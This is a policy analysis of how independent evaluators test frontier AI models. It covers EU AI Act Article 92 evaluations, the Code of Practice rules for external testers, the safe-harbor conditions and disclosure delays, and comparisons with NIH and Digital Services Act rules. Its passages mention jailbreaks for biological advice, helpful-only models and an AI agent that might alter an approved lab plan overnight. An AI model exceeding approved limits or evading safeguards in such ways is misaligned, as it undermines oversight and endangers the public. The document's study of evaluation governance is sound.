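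NIH is revising its rules for laboratory accidents. Its current guidelines cover work with modified genetic material, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Under the draft, universities would have to report any infection that someone may have caught in a laboratory, any escape that could endanger the community, and every incident in the two highest-containment types of laboratory, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). They would not have to report a leaked AI transcript. The rules would also apply only to institutions that NIH supports, whereas GovAI wants broader participation.

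The fourth step matters for a kind of test that may become more common, in which evaluators measure what an AI agent can do in biology by letting it run real experiments in an automated laboratory instead of asking it questions. This test would involve an actual organism, so most of the mismatches with the DURC process would disappear. A university committee could review the organism and the planned experiments in the usual way. But the agent might change the plan halfway through, perhaps overnight, so the equipment would need to stop automatically when an experiment went beyond what the committee had approved.

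## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on the companies that develop AI models, whereas the American biology rules work mainly through research grants. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Developers have to test these models, including by red teaming, and reduce any systemic risks they find.

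Outsiders can test a model in two ways. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can test it directly or appoint experts to do so. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to bring in external evaluators, whom they choose themselves.

### How the Commission can test a model

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has had its powers since August 2, 2026. According to *Article 92* in the Commission's online edition of the Act, the Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents don't show whether it is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Office's panel of scientists.

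A test would probably go through these steps:

1. The Office asks the company for documents and other information.
2. If the answers leave doubts, it can discuss the company's internal tests and safeguards with the company.
3. It consults a board of representatives from the member states.
4. The Commission formally requests access to the model, giving its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.
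5. The Office or its appointed experts run the test.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fine can be as much as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lists what the European Commission can ask for, including the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during use. Access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees, which is what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for in September. The Commission can also set minimum technical standards, so the company can't meet a request with a slow or restricted connection. But the access has to suit the purpose of the test, so a check for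 racial bias in a chatbot's answers would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of what testers do, as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. This keeps an evaluator's questions secret from the company, but it also removes records that could reveal whether someone had misused a helpful-only model. The Commission would therefore be wise to keep its own log of a biological test.

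### Who can test for the Commission?

The Commission can find experts through a public call, keep a standing list of them, or hire them through ordinary procurement. It can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June, and most of them work in academia.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the company under examination, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The AEF-1 checklist doesn't go back as far, since it covers only current jobs.

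These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. An automatic ban would probably have excluded all four of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Few groups have as much experience testing the most capable models as they do, and most of those groups gained it by working with the companies. The Commission will often have to choose between experience and independence from the industry.

A company can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they don't meet the legal criteria. This should make it hard for a company to remove a critic.

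Experts must protect business secrets and other confidential information, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The regulation gives experts no right to publish and does not oblige the Commission to publish their results. A virologist who found that a model could help with a pathogen would have to rely on the Commission to act. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and an apparent breach of the Act.

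### Requests for information, but no known test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, monitoring of how people use models, and evaluation by outside testers.

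The break-ins during cybersecurity tests made these questions more urgent. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office reportedly judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Nothing public shows that the Commission has yet used Article 92 to test a model.

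Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and generally does not apply to testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Act does not cover them, the Office will have limited power over models that companies use only internally.

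Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the independent experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Office's AI safety unit. They pointed out that the British institute had recruited specialists from leading AI companies by hiring quickly and offering pay that was unusually high for government. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

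Access alone would also leave some questions open. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office still relies on companies' own views of what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which companies would have to reveal but could still make for themselves. A test under Article 92 would let the Office make its own choices, but a unit of 36 people can do that for only a few models.

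### The dispute over outside evaluation

The Act requires companies to test their most capable models but doesn't specify who should do it. Its preamble mentions both internal and independent external tests, to be used as appropriate. The Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply, therefore had to settle whether outside testing should be the norm.

Drafts of the code from early 2025 called for independent outside assessments. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, complained that these would be burdensome. Companies also argued that the drafts went beyond the Act, which was a reasonable objection because the code was supposed to explain existing duties. But if companies could always choose internal testing, they could keep assessing their own models without outside review. The final text, published in July 2025, made external evaluation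 the rule for models with systemic risk, with two exemptions.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The Commission could test Meta's models under Article 92, but Meta has not made the Code's promises to external evaluators.

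### Testing before a release

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has two sets of rules for external evaluators, both numbered 3.5. Appendix 3.5 mainly concerns the full risk assessment that a company makes before releasing a model, while Measure 3.5 concerns access after release.

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and suitable security procedures. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of qualifications for evaluation teams in general, including a PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. Equivalent experience also counts, so a skilled tester without a degree could qualify. The company picks the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office.

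The company must then provide adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access can include internal data and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The Code is vague about what counts as "adequate", which Charnock and colleagues try to clarify by defining three levels of access. People who get access to an unreleased model's weights may also have to pass a background check.

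The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio's pre-release access to GPT-5.5 lasted at most six business days. This suggests that companies may interpret the example loosely, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI may have used other evaluators too.

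A company doesn't need an external evaluator for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model could therefore need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biology. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on tests relevant to that risk, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase it. The company must also have no reason to expect new dangers. A small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already tested would be a good candidate for the exemption.

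The other exemption applies if a company starts looking for a qualified evaluator early but can't appoint one. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days, separate from the 20 days for testing. A company that offered poor terms might attract nobody suitable and still claim this exemption. It would have to justify the claim to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough to release.

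The two exemptions could also combine to leave two successive models without outside testing, which may be unintended. A company that finds no evaluator for one model can still complete its own risk assessment and send the AI Office a report. That model can then serve as the safe comparison for the next one. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting only comparison models that an outsider has tested.

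The AI Office receives much more information than the public does. A company has to send it an unredacted report, except where national security law requires redactions. The report includes any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and at least five random examples of questions and answers from each relevant test. The company only has to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so independent researchers can't use the examples to check the company's conclusions.

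### Free access after a release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
- its chain of thought, if available
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought if available

The company must publish its criteria for assessing applicants. It can set different criteria, numbers of researchers and security measures for each kind of access. For example, it could let 200 researchers test the public version but only five use the helpful-only version, in a secure room. This combines the wide access one camp wants with the vetting favored by the other.

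Published criteria improve on the programs that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024, because rejected applicants can compare their applications with a standard. But the Code sets no deadline for answering applicants, doesn't require reasons for a refusal and provides no appeal. It also leaves "adequate" undefined, so a company could argue that three evaluators were enough. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

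The Code also limits what companies can do with the tests. After release, a company may look at an evaluator's results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs permission to train its model on them. Before release, it needs permission to store or analyze the questions and answers. The pre-release rule keeps a company from preparing its model for the test. But a company that can't look at the conversations will also find it harder to notice an evaluator misusing a helpful-only model.

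### Five conditions for protection

Companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for running tests or publishing the findings, provided the evaluators meet five conditions. The promise covers both the legal and technical protections in the safe harbor proposed in 2024.

| Condition | How it might apply |
|---|---|
| Don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission | Automated testing that slows the service by accident would remain protected |
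| Don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law | An evaluator who comes across such data must keep only what is necessary, not share it, and delete it as soon as possible |
| Don't intentionally use the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security | It is unclear whether getting a model to write a dangerous protocol could count |
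| Don't use the findings to threaten anyone | Publishing on a timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat |
| Follow the company's published disclosure procedure | The procedure can delay publication, normally for at most 30 business days |

The third condition matters most to someone testing for dangerous biological capabilities. Such a test may deliberately produce hazardous instructions, though its purpose is to protect the public. The sensible interpretation is that an evaluator who works securely and follows an agreed plan has not broken the condition. Otherwise a company could invite an evaluator to test a helpful-only model and then punish them for the hazardous instructions it produced.

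The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap. An evaluator who carelessly emailed a virus protocol to the wrong address might still be protected, because they hadn't meant to endanger anyone, unless they had broken the disclosure procedure. A company could cover this by putting security duties in the evaluator's contract. But if it closed a careless evaluator's account under that contract, the evaluator might call this retaliation, so the Commission should clarify that companies may close an account to contain a leak.

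### Who decides whether to extend the delay?

Suppose an evaluator tells a company on Monday, September 7 that a simple prompt makes its model give good advice about a toxin. Ignoring public holidays, the company can normally delay publication until October 19. It can ask for a longer delay only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk.

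The Code doesn't specify who decides whether a delay in publication is justified. In practice the company decides first, because it writes the disclosure procedure and an evaluator who ignores that procedure loses protection. The evaluator can publish anyway and hope that the AI Office or a court later agrees the delay was unjustified, but a small nonprofit may not want to take that risk.

The exception is necessary because some findings, such as a working jailbreak for biological advice, could increase systemic risk. But it is also most likely to apply to the findings that would embarrass a company most. The evaluator could reduce the conflict by announcing that the safeguard failed while withholding the prompt. It would also help if a company that wanted more than 30 business days had to give the AI Office its reasons and propose a new date. The Office could then ask a member of its Scientific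 Panel to judge the hazard.

### Who counts as an evaluator?

The promise not to retaliate protects "independent external evaluators". Under the Code's definition, these evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free to reach their own conclusions. That seems to include a researcher who opens an ordinary account and tests a chatbot without asking permission.

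But the promise comes immediately after the rules for selecting evaluators and giving them access, and it refers to "the" independent external evaluators. The more natural reading is that it protects only the people a company has accepted. If so, an external evaluator with a helpful-only model has more protection than an independent researcher who asks the public version whether women make good engineers. The Commission could settle the question by stating that the promise covers anyone who meets the definition and the five conditions.

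A paid evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer surely depends on that developer financially. The Code sets no threshold for when a smaller share becomes dependence, but it does call for contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest.

The AI Office has been working on these standards. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July 15, on the qualifications and independence that companies' external evaluators should have. Applicants needed experience of testing models for systemic risks or a strong record of work on governing such tests. Those criteria favor people already in the field and would have excluded many civil-rights researchers, who might have asked different questions about independence. The workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission appoints itself.

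The Office has since reported on the workshop in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams would not depend on a company's invitation, but staffing them would take a long time if the AI Office can't fill its own unit.

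### What a bias auditor gains

Independent researchers who study everyday harms gain less from the Code than those who study catastrophic risks. Companies must always assess four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

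The final Code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, and it names non-discrimination as an example. But each company decides whether such a risk is systemic, and one test is whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Bias will often fail that test because older and weaker models are biased too. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Maltese may therefore have no claim to free access.

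That researcher can still use an ordinary account, with whatever protection the company's own rules provide. If the results suggest that the company has broken the law, the researcher can send them to the AI Office through a complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The tool doesn't give researchers access to a model.

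Such researchers fare better under another European law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. They can apply to a national regulator for data that a large platform would rather keep private. The regulator checks their university or institute, funding, security and need for the data. If it approves, it tells the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger its security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to accept the changes.

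| | Free access under the AI code | Vetted access under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI company | A national regulator |
| Who must take part | Companies that sign the code | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Harms covered | Systemic risks, mainly the four that companies must always assess | Include discrimination, threats to elections, and harm to public health or children |
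| What researchers receive | A model, possibly with few safeguards | Data that the platform holds |
| Publication | A company can normally delay it for at most 30 business days | Researchers must make their results public free of charge |

The platform law is an imperfect model. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organization, which excludes many journalists and self-employed auditors, but some nonprofit researchers can get publicly visible data more easily. The vetted route also opened only in October 2025, after a long wait for detailed rules. Still, the Commission has enforced researchers' access, fining the social media platform X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data.

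The law could also matter for chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold. A researcher could use data from such a service to study what people ask and how the answers differ between languages. But the law gives researchers access to data, not to a helpful-only model, so it would do little to help them test whether ChatGPT can help someone make a weapon.

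The EU could combine the two systems by letting a regulator approve researchers who want to test public models for discrimination and similar harms, and by requiring companies to keep those researchers' accounts open. These researchers would need no special version of the model and would produce very little that could help an attacker. A different panel that includes biosecurity experts could review applications to use helpful-only models, with stricter security rules and a right of appeal.
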